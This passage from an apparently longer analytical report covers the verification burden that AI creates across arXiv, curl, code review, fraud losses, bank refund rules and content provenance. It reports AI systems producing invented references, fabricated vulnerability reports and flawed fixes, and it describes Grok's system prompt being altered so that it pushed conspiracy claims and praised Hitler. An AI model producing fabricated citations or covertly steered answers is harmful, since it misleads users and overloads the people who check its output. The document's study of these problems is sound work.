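| 0 | 80 / 20 | 40 / 20 |
| 10 | 72 / 28 | 36 / 28 |
| 20 | 64 / 36 | 32 / 36 |
| 30 | 56 / 44 | 28 / 44 |
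| 40 | 48 / 52 | 24 / 52 |

If the reviewer accepts fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's errors even when no author has copied it. Kuhle proposes letting summaries draw on unreviewed papers, which restores the 37.5 percent threshold. But open collections of papers receive large amounts of AI-written work, and one major server has stopped accepting some kinds of unreviewed computer science papers.

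A summary that passes the threshold is still useful. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, so is the summary. But a summary of many independent papers would almost always have been right, and when the AI is wrong, everyone who uses its summary gets the same wrong answer.

These thresholds assume that the summary counts every source equally and that careful authors' errors are unrelated. If the summary could recognise copied papers and give them half weight, it would fail only when they made up more than about 55 percent of the total. If authors who use the AI adopted its answer only half the time, the limit would be 75 percent. If careful authors shared errors, the threshold would be lower.

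The same arithmetic applies to planted articles. On a subject with ten careful articles, eight of them right, six copies of a false claim are enough to tie the vote. A network like Pravda could plant six articles with very little effort, which suggests that obscure subjects are the easiest targets. This fits research by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

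### Who can change the answers

An assistant's owner can change its answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its maker, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies after receiving a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company removed the instruction and apologised.

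Users noticed these changes quickly because the answers were so strange, but a slight change of emphasis would be harder to see. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) describe how outsiders could detect one. They ask an assistant the same questions at two different times and use software to measure how far the average meaning of its answers has moved. They then shuffle the two sets of answers many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

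In an experiment with Grok 4's real system prompt, this method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where nothing had changed. It detects only that the answers differ, so an ordinary upgrade could also trigger it. Someone would still have to read the answers to find out whether they had become more biased.

On X, one company hosts the posts, decides which ones people see and supplies the AI that checks them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published recommendation code and found that Grok also helps moderate, annotate and rank posts. In 13 places, the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. If Grok misjudged a claim, the same error could affect both how many people saw a post and the answer they got when they asked Grok about it. The audit does not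 show whether this has happened.

Governments can influence answers too. Mediaweek (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 percent of the time in a NewsGuard test. The test used only ten claims and does not show whether the failures came from government pressure, the companies' own choices, or the training data.

A government that controls its country's media can also affect foreign models. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They think the pattern came from the available text, which would not require any government to give the companies orders.

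### Is AI worse than what it replaces?

People relied on a few gatekeepers long before chatbots. Wack told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs", and a few companies also controlled the search engines that chatbots are replacing. In NPR's test, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did worse. The AI Security Institute found that researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge as much as searching the internet did, even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive.

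Rival assistants also disagree often enough for users to learn from comparing them. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only about half of the posts that both rated. NewsGuard found that Copilot and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek both repeated a false claim about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. When NPR's researchers asked ChatGPT about the petition, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

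Asking a second assistant takes only seconds, and disagreement shows that at least one answer needs more work. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if both assistants cite the same page. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield suggests asking the same chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources, which he says usually produces a better answer.

This is a good reply to the idea that AI has ended an age of independent checking. It is less convincing for breaking news and obscure subjects, where assistants are more likely to find the same bad sources. Chatbot mistakes may also be harder to catch than newspaper mistakes, because rivals can read what a newspaper prints, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer.

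To find out whether shared failure has become more likely, researchers would need to compare the independence of AI checkers with that of the sources people would otherwise use. The accuracy audits score each assistant separately, so they cannot show this. Kohli's formula could be extended to give popular systems more weight:

effective number of checkers = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼφᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of all checks that system i handles, and φᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of systems i and j, which is 1 when i = j. Five equally popular assistants with correlations of 0.39 would count as about 2.0 checkers. If one of them handled 60 percent of checks and the other four handled 10 percent each, the figure would fall to 1.6.

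A fair test would put true and false claims that people actually ask about, including breaking news and obscure subjects, to the consumer versions of the assistants. Researchers would then calculate the same figure for newspapers, fact-checkers and search results, along with each group's error rate. If the assistants were less independent than these older sources and misled more people at once, the worry about concentration would be justified. If they were less independent but accurate enough to make shared errors rarer, people would be safer relying on them than on the older sources.

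## What institutions' own records show

Archives, software projects and courts have to deal with everything people send them, and some count what arrives. Their records cover years of real submissions and show how each institution responded. They seldom show how long checking took and cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv is an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission is suitable, without reviewing it in full. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month's papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about two for every nine papers. 闻乐 (2026), of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI,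 adds that submissions in artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years.

AI probably explains much of this growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background.

arXiv has tightened its rules at least four times since October 2025. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. By July, authors risked a year's suspension for posting AI output they had clearly not checked, such as invented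 references, CERN Courier (2026) reports. In October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including any that moderators reject.

The limit had no visible effect in its first month. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, about 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth had averaged just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge by. However, the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

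### False reports, then true ones

curl is free software for transferring data, and billions of phones, cars and televisions contain it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes detailed records of the security reports that strangers send in. From 2019, curl paid for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The scheme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 of them, Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In 2025, people began sending in large numbers of flaws that AI had invented.

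| Period | New reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1 or 2 a week | over 15% |
| 2025 | 2 to 4 a week | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day | 15–16% |

Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of the team have only three hours a week for curl. When 15 percent of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. At 5 percent, it spends 30 to 240 hours.

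LWN, a news site about free software, lists what Stenberg tried first. A form that made people declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The number of reports fell at first. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how it then rose to a record, though the new reports were mostly accurate. Better AI models probably contributed more to this than the end of payments, which would not explain the rise in volume. The improvement gave the team more work. Stenberg notes in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each, because someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, find out when it arose and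 write a public warning.

In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one described the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner had found real faults in 41 cases, but people had to work out which ones mattered. The team could not safely ignore such reports, because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability in curl (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, November 14, 2026).

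During one week in October, curl received about ten vulnerability reports a day. It responded by handling all but the most serious ones in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that each report still takes as much work, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The change therefore shifts some of the burden from the maintainers to the users.

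### A company that doubled its code

The extra work at curl came from outside. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that deliberately created its own. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests are changes to a program's code that developers propose and colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

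After ten months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

| Pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by any person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
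| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. Stenberg reports on daniel.haxx.se that AI reviewers often spot another problem or two when people can find no more, although he still considers human reviews much better.

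### Patents, courts and newsrooms

Records from other institutions are more limited. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A single month's increase could also reflect a deadline or a few very large applicants.

Lawyers and members of the public have cited cases in court that AI invented. In one example Naito describes, neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that was later overturned on appeal. Employers face a similar problem with applications, and Schneier on Security describes them using AI to review applicants.

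Newsrooms share some of their checking work. The news agency AFP and the University of Sheffield helped build a browser tool that compares posts and images with claims fact-checkers have already debunked. It also flags unreliable websites and estimates whether AI wrote a text. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider tool has more than 140,000 users. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, 61 percent said they used it often or very often. Some respondents worked for AFP, and frequent use does not show how much time the tool saves.

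### Approvals without reading

Naito calls review "nominal" when approvals continue but reviewers no longer examine submissions properly. It sets in when this remains true for long:

V × L > C

Here V is the number of submissions, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have. The silent approvals at the software company may be an example, but a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

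An institution's records can show a steady number of caught errors while the number it misses grows. Suppose reviewers get 1,000 submissions, 50 of which contain a serious error, and they catch 80 percent of the errors, or 40, and miss 10. Submissions then double while the reviewers' hours stay the same, and with half the time for each one they catch only 40 percent of the errors. They now catch 40 out of 100, the same number as before, and miss 60, six times as many.

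Research on patent examiners suggests that this loss of quality is real. When promotions cut the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

One way to detect review that exists in name only is to plant submissions with known errors and count how many get through, as employers do with fake phishing emails. Another is to look for mistakes that a basic check would have caught. According to Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted by two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. This shows that reviewers did not check those papers' references, though they may have read the rest.

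*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research at an AI company and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The audits are still only a proposal, but checking a sample would take far less time than reviewing everything again, and an approver would find it harder to fake understanding than to add a few comments.

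Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if submissions keep growing. Naito calculates that at 30 percent growth a year, doubling reviewers' capacity would absorb 2.6 years of growth. That assumes review does not get much faster, and as in Kuhle's model, the result depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as writing. Naito doubts that AI can solve the problem, because somebody must check its verdicts too. But people could estimate the AI's error rate by checking a sample of its verdicts, which takes much less work than checking them all.

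### Who gets shut out

Institutions have responded to the extra submissions in five main ways.

| Response | Example | Who gains | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the door | curl took no security reports in July 2026 | Reviewers | Every sender, honest or not |
| Charging or rationing | arXiv's limit of two papers a month | People who submit rarely | Prolific honest authors; if there is a fee, people with little money |
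| Requiring identity or reputation | arXiv's endorsements | Established authors | Newcomers without contacts |
| Screening with AI | The software company's automated reviews | Reviewers, and senders who want a quick answer | People whose work the AI misjudges |
| Shifting proof to the sender | arXiv's suspensions for unchecked AI output | Reviewers, and unknown senders with good evidence | People without the time or skill to supply proof |

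Closing submissions for a month worked well for curl's maintainers. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that they rested and caught up on other work. Paying customers kept their support, and no emergency arose. Courts and patent offices could not do the same, because people have a legal right to use them.

Many people have suggested that curl charge a fee for each report. Stenberg has resisted because international payments and refunds would create more work, and some people with real findings would stay away. Naito adds that a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people. Limiting the number of submissions avoids excluding people this way, but it encourages them to put more into each submission, so the total amount to read may keep growing. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, curl now allows each contributor only two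 open pull requests at a time. This gives contributors a reason to finish one change before starting another.

Reputation works as a check only if a bad one is hard to replace. Someone with a bad record on HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, can open a new account. An endorsement from an established scientist is harder to get, including for honest researchers who have no such contacts. This is a loss, because the archive used to let newcomers show their work before anyone knew them.

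AI screening can be unfair to people who write in a second language. Naito cites a test in which widely used detectors labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but an institution would need to test them on such writers' work before relying on them. AI code reviewers also give developers more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they are reviewing are valid.

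Language rules can exclude people even without AI screening. A critic at idrissi.eu argues that arXiv's language policy pushes authors to give up writing in their own languages, and asks why arXiv cannot find a mathematician to screen papers in French or Mandarin.

Punishing unchecked AI output is fairer to unknown authors because it depends on what they did, but it probably won't reduce the volume much. The Next Web describes a study that found a fabricated reference in about 1 in 277 papers in early 2026, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023. At that rate, about 146 of arXiv's 40,363 papers in September would have contained one. A section chair must also confirm each suspension, and authors can appeal, so enforcing the penalty takes up some of the time it is meant to save.

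### The case for allowing AI help

Schneier and Sanders think institutions should avoid shutting out everyone who writes with AI, because AI gives more people the writing help that the wealthy have long paid for. Many researchers whose first language is not English needed such help, and it was expensive.

Schneier and Sanders judge each use of AI by whom it gives power to. A citizen who uses AI to describe her own experience to a legislator gains a way to be heard that others could already buy, while a lobbying group that uses it to send hundreds of letters under different names makes her harder to hear. They would therefore aim the rules at fraud. The magazine *Clarkesworld* has since reopened to submissions and says it can separate human stories from AI-generated ones, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or program can keep doing so. Magazines that want only human writing may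 have to limit themselves to authors they trust.

Their distinction between help and fraud is useful for deciding what to punish, but it does less to reduce the workload. Most of the reports curl has received recently are honest and accurate, but there are still too many of them.

### When a computer can check the proof

In mathematics, the sender can sometimes supply proof that the receiver can check with very little work. Lean is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core of the program then checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the author is unknown or famous.

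On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That leaves about 400 for people to read or translate into formal code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026). A proof checker rejects a step that depends on such an error.

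The checker establishes that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the theorem means what the paper says it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. An author who forgets this may prove something other than the intended result. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, so any theorem about all such objects is true but empty. Readers must therefore study the statement and definitions, but they can leave the proof to the computer. They also have to decide whether the result is new and important, and what it helps them understand.

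Most legal arguments and job applications have no formal version that a computer could check in full, though software can check some parts, such as whether a cited case exists. Security reports are in between. AI now makes it easy to include a small program that triggers the reported flaw, which shows that the flaw is real but not whether it puts anyone at risk. The curl team had to determine whether it did for all 45 of the scanner's findings.

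### How typical these institutions are

Institutions have more reason to publish figures when they are overwhelmed, and journalists have more reason to report them. Such cases can show that an institution can be overwhelmed and how one responded, but not how many others are overwhelmed or how much work the average institution has. The software company was also unusual in having a public target and no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound.

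curl offers a rare comparison with its peers. HackerOne looked at a year of reports to open-source projects that paid for them, up to about the time curl ended its scheme. curl's numbers had risen sharply, while those of others, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Anyone who took curl as typical in 2025 would have greatly overestimated the problem. By August 2026, however, other security teams that Stenberg belongs to were also receiving a steady flood of reports, so curl may have been early more than exceptional.

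## Fraud losses and the rules on who pays

The records of archives and software projects show how much checking institutions do, while fraud statistics measure what people lose when nobody checks or a check fails.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints.

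The FBI's count of AI-related fraud may be far too low because it depends on what victims notice. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, but someone who falls for a well-written text message can't tell whether a program wrote it. In investment fraud, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of $8.6 billion in losses. The FBI takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, which is plausible, but criminals can also run these scams without AI. The count can also include scams that didn't use AI, since a complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform mentions AI even if people wrote every message.

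The averages also don't show that AI made losses larger. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most crimes, and it made up 19 percent of the complaints that mentioned AI but only 7 percent of all complaints. This difference accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the $40,000 and $21,000 averages. Complaints that mentioned AI had higher average losses in some types of fraud but not in others.

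| Type of fraud | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $118,000 |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and family emergency | $30,000 | $40,000 |

The $224,000 figure comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could explain it. Family-emergency scams with cloned voices, like the call to Del Mastro, accounted for just over $5 million of the reported losses.

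### The Arup video call

In early 2024, criminals got past an employee's doubts and stole HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* gives the police account without naming the firm. Arup later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

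1. An employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office, who invited him to a video call about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first.
2. He joined the call and saw several apparent colleagues. All of them were fakes, according to police statements in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The criminals had built them from public video and audio.
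3. The fake officer gave instructions and soon ended the call on a pretext. The video was a recording, so there was no real conversation.
4. More instructions followed by instant message, and the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.
5. He checked with the head office and discovered the fraud. About a week had passed since the first contact.

The check in the last step would have stopped the fraud if the employee had made it before the first transfer. Making it just after that transfer could still have saved most of the money, since the transfers averaged HK$13 million each. The video call was not a separate channel, because the invitation came from the criminals. The employee may have thought it was a check because it let him see the person whose email he had doubted.

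An unexpected question would probably have exposed this recording too. Hong Kong's police advise people to test what a caller knows or ask the caller to turn their head. These tests may fail against a fake that can respond live, but a call to the head office would still expose the fraud.

Arup's case shows what is possible, but not how common such frauds are. Hong Kong's police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024.

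### Why liability affects who checks

Whoever bears a loss has a reason to pay for checks that prevent it. Suppose a bank could add a check that costs 20p per payment and would stop one £3,000 scam in every 10,000 payments. The check would prevent an average of 30p in losses per payment, which is more than it costs. The bank would gain 10p per payment if it had to refund victims in full, but would lose 20p if customers bore the losses.

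If the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half the loss, the sender's bank saves only 15p by spending 20p, and may not spend it unless the other bank contributes. But the recipient's bank then also has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money, which the sender's bank cannot easily see.

Governments have divided these losses in different ways.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Payments covered | Who bears the loss |
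|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force since October 2024 | Domestic transfers that customers were tricked into making | The two banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
| European Union | Final vote due on 14 December; applies about 21 months after entering into force | Payments to criminals posing as the customer's own bank | The customer's bank |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Unauthorised payments after certain phishing scams | A bank that neglected its duties, then a phone company that did; otherwise the customer |
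| United States | Long-standing federal law | Electronic payments the customer did not authorise | Mostly the bank; customers usually bear the loss from payments they were tricked into making |

Britain's rule is the broadest of the four. It covers authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal persuades someone to send money from their own account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the terms. The sender's bank must normally refund the victim within five business days and may deduct up to £100. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, but excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

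The EU's new regulation has a narrower refund right, described in The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). It applies when a criminal poses as the customer's own bank through a channel that seems to belong to the bank, such as its phone number. Someone who pays a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser has no claim under this provision. Phone and internet companies will have to take measures against impersonation on their networks. Banks will also have to delay raising a customer's payment limit, by four hours unless the customer has chosen otherwise, so that a criminal cannot talk someone into raising the limit and emptying the account at once.

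Until the regulation applies, EU law mainly protects people whose payments were unauthorised. In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced a ruling (*Payment services*, 2026) on a Polish customer who had typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund, alleging gross negligence. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment first, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove gross negligence.

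Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework instead gives banks and phone companies specific duties. For example, banks must send alerts about outgoing payments, and phone companies must filter scam text messages. A firm that fulfils its duties owes victims nothing. This makes costs predictable for firms but gives them little financial reason to do more than these duties require. By contrast, a bank that must refund victims regardless of its precautions has a reason to adopt any check that costs less than the fraud it prevents. Singapore's framework also excludes payments that victims knowingly made.

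US law makes a similar distinction. If a thief uses stolen login details to move money electronically, the bank generally has to refund most or all of it. If the thief persuades the customer to send the money, the customer usually has no legal right to a refund, although some payment services voluntarily refund victims of certain impersonation scams.

### What happened in Britain

Frontier Economics, which the British regulator commissioned to evaluate the rule's first year, found that the share of losses banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share, 88 percent or £316 million, for the first 18 months, but this excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, and nearly a third were outside the rule. Banks closed 82 percent of claims within five business days.

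Frontier Economics also found that losses from these scams were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 as small scams became more common.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the banks with the most to lose improved most. In the sample, the five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut the rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most. Part of this difference may be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. But several banks also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in better controls.

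The figures also miss many frauds that take a long time to discover. To keep the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, but investment scams can take 18 months to come to light. Some criminals probably switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Annual reported losses from scam payments sent abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, it would offset more than half of the £73 million.

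Banks paid out about the same total in refunds as before, because total losses fell but banks refunded a larger share of them. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detecting and preventing fraud. These figures roughly show what the banks' extra verification work cost. Frontier Economics estimates a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, after allowing for slow frauds and assuming that the rule caused the whole rise in payments abroad. The true result is probably better, because this estimate leaves out the distress that victims avoided and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

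Honest customers now face more warnings and delays, mainly on payments that banks consider risky. Use of the payment system has kept growing, and the evaluators found little evidence of serious harm. However, they had no count of the genuine payments that banks delayed or blocked, so it is unclear how many the rule affected.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

If banks bear the losses, careful customers mostly save the banks' money, as Herley pointed out about phishing. Critics of refunds therefore worry that customers will stop checking for scams or invent them to claim money.

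The British figures give little support to this worry. Banks rejected 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5 percent because they concluded that the customer had made up the scam. In a survey in January 2025, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, so most could not have been relying on it for a refund. Victims also lose more than money. In the same survey, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects, which can include shame and distress.

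Rejection rates are a poor measure of customers' carelessness because they depend on what banks can prove. Banks told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply, and a few suspected that false claims had risen but could not prove it. One bank rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others rejected none.

The rule was also a modest change, because banks that handled about 90 percent of payments were already refunding 68 percent of losses in 2023 under a voluntary code. Firms outside the code refunded 17 percent, yet scam losses were almost four times higher on payments the code did not cover. That is the opposite of what we would expect if refunds made customers careless, although the two groups of firms differed in other ways.

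The objection that refunds make people careless is most plausible for small online purchases. A buyer who knows about the refund rule might take a chance on a doubtful seller, and scams of this kind increased in 2025. The objection is much less plausible for a parent who believes that somebody is holding her child. Deducting up to £100 from each refund is a better response to carelessness than refusing refunds altogether, because it gives the buyer a reason to be careful and costs the parent little compared with her loss.

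### Who is still exposed

Del Mastro would probably have had no right to a refund under any of these four systems. She and her husband sent the money themselves, it went abroad, and the caller did not pose as their bank. Arup would have been too large to qualify under the British rule, which would have covered only a tiny part of its loss anyway.

Cryptocurrency leaves a larger gap. About 74 percent of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI were in complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency. The British rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so if the United States copied it with that exclusion, many of the largest losses might still not be covered.

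Older people lose the most. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses in 2025, 37 percent of the total, and they accounted for 39 percent of AI-related losses. Their average loss was about $112,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $38,500 overall. In Britain, banks cannot reject a customer's claim for lack of care if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to avoid the fraud. But some banks identified vulnerable customers in 2 percent of claims and others in 38 percent, so a victim's chance of reimbursement may depend on which bank assesses the claim.

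Refunds help the person who sent the money but not the person whose face or voice the criminals copied. That person may have to warn friends, answer accusations and ask websites to remove the fakes. Hong Kong police recorded 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024. Members of the public had reported 19 of them, and platforms removed all 21 when the police asked.

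To get a refund in Britain, victims must report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. They are also expected to have considered the bank's warnings. Under the new EU regulation, victims will have to notify the bank without undue delay and report the scam to the police. The bank will then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it will have to prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. Customers will not have to supply information that they could not reasonably be expected to have. Neither refund right depends on showing that the criminal used AI, so victims don't have to prove, after a phone call has ended, that the voice was synthetic.

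## Signed media, watermarks and call-backs in practice

Under refund rules, people get their money back after a check has failed. Other measures are meant to make checking quick enough that people do it before they believe a message or send money. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record to a photo, and an AI generator can hide a watermark in its output. A platform can confirm who holds an account, and the recipient of a message can call back on a known number or ask for a family passphrase.

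| Measure | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Work left for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A particular signer vouched for the file's history, and the protected parts have not changed since | A broken signature shows that something changed; a missing record shows very little | Decide whether to trust the signer |
| Watermark | A particular company's AI made or altered the file | Very little | Find the right company's checker, then decide whether the use of AI matters |
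| Verified account | The holder passed the issuer's check, which may have involved a passport or only a payment | Very little | Find out what the issuer checks |
| Call-back or passphrase | The named person made the request | A denial or a wrong phrase points to fraud; an unanswered call leaves the question open | Stop, then make the call or ask for the phrase |

### One photograph, from camera to feed

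The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies, publishes the main standard for provenance and calls its signed records Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to produce them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose a press photographer photographs a flood with such a camera.

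1. The camera calculates a short code from the image, which would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. It stores the code with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs this record with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority shows whose key it is.
2. A picture editor crops the photo. Software that supports the standard adds the crop to the history and signs the new version. Other software may drop the record.
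3. The newspaper posts the photo on social media. Most platforms discard the record during the upload. Taking a screenshot has the same effect.
4. A reader scrolls past the photo. If the platform has kept the record, she may see a small "Cr" icon that opens the history. Usually she sees only the photo.

A reader with the original file can upload it to a free checking website. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list. "Valid" means the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. The third result is that the website found no record.

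A publisher can guard against losing the record by adding a watermark to the image or storing a fingerprint, a numerical summary of the image. A checker can use either to find a stored copy of the record. C2PA acknowledges that people can defeat watermarks and that fingerprint matching is inexact.

According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a signature can show that the signed statements have not changed, but it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene is genuine. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, adds that the standard leaves some parts of a file unprotected.

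The signing equipment can also fail. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera that let people combine fake and genuine images and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates in 2025.

### When a missing record is evidence

How much a missing record should worry a reader depends on how many genuine photos have one:

P(fake | no record) = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

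Here f is the share of all photos that are fake, and a is the share of genuine photos that still have their record when the reader sees them. The formula assumes that no fake carries a camera's signature. The table shows the results if 10 percent of photos are fake.

| Genuine photos with a surviving record | Chance that a photo without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
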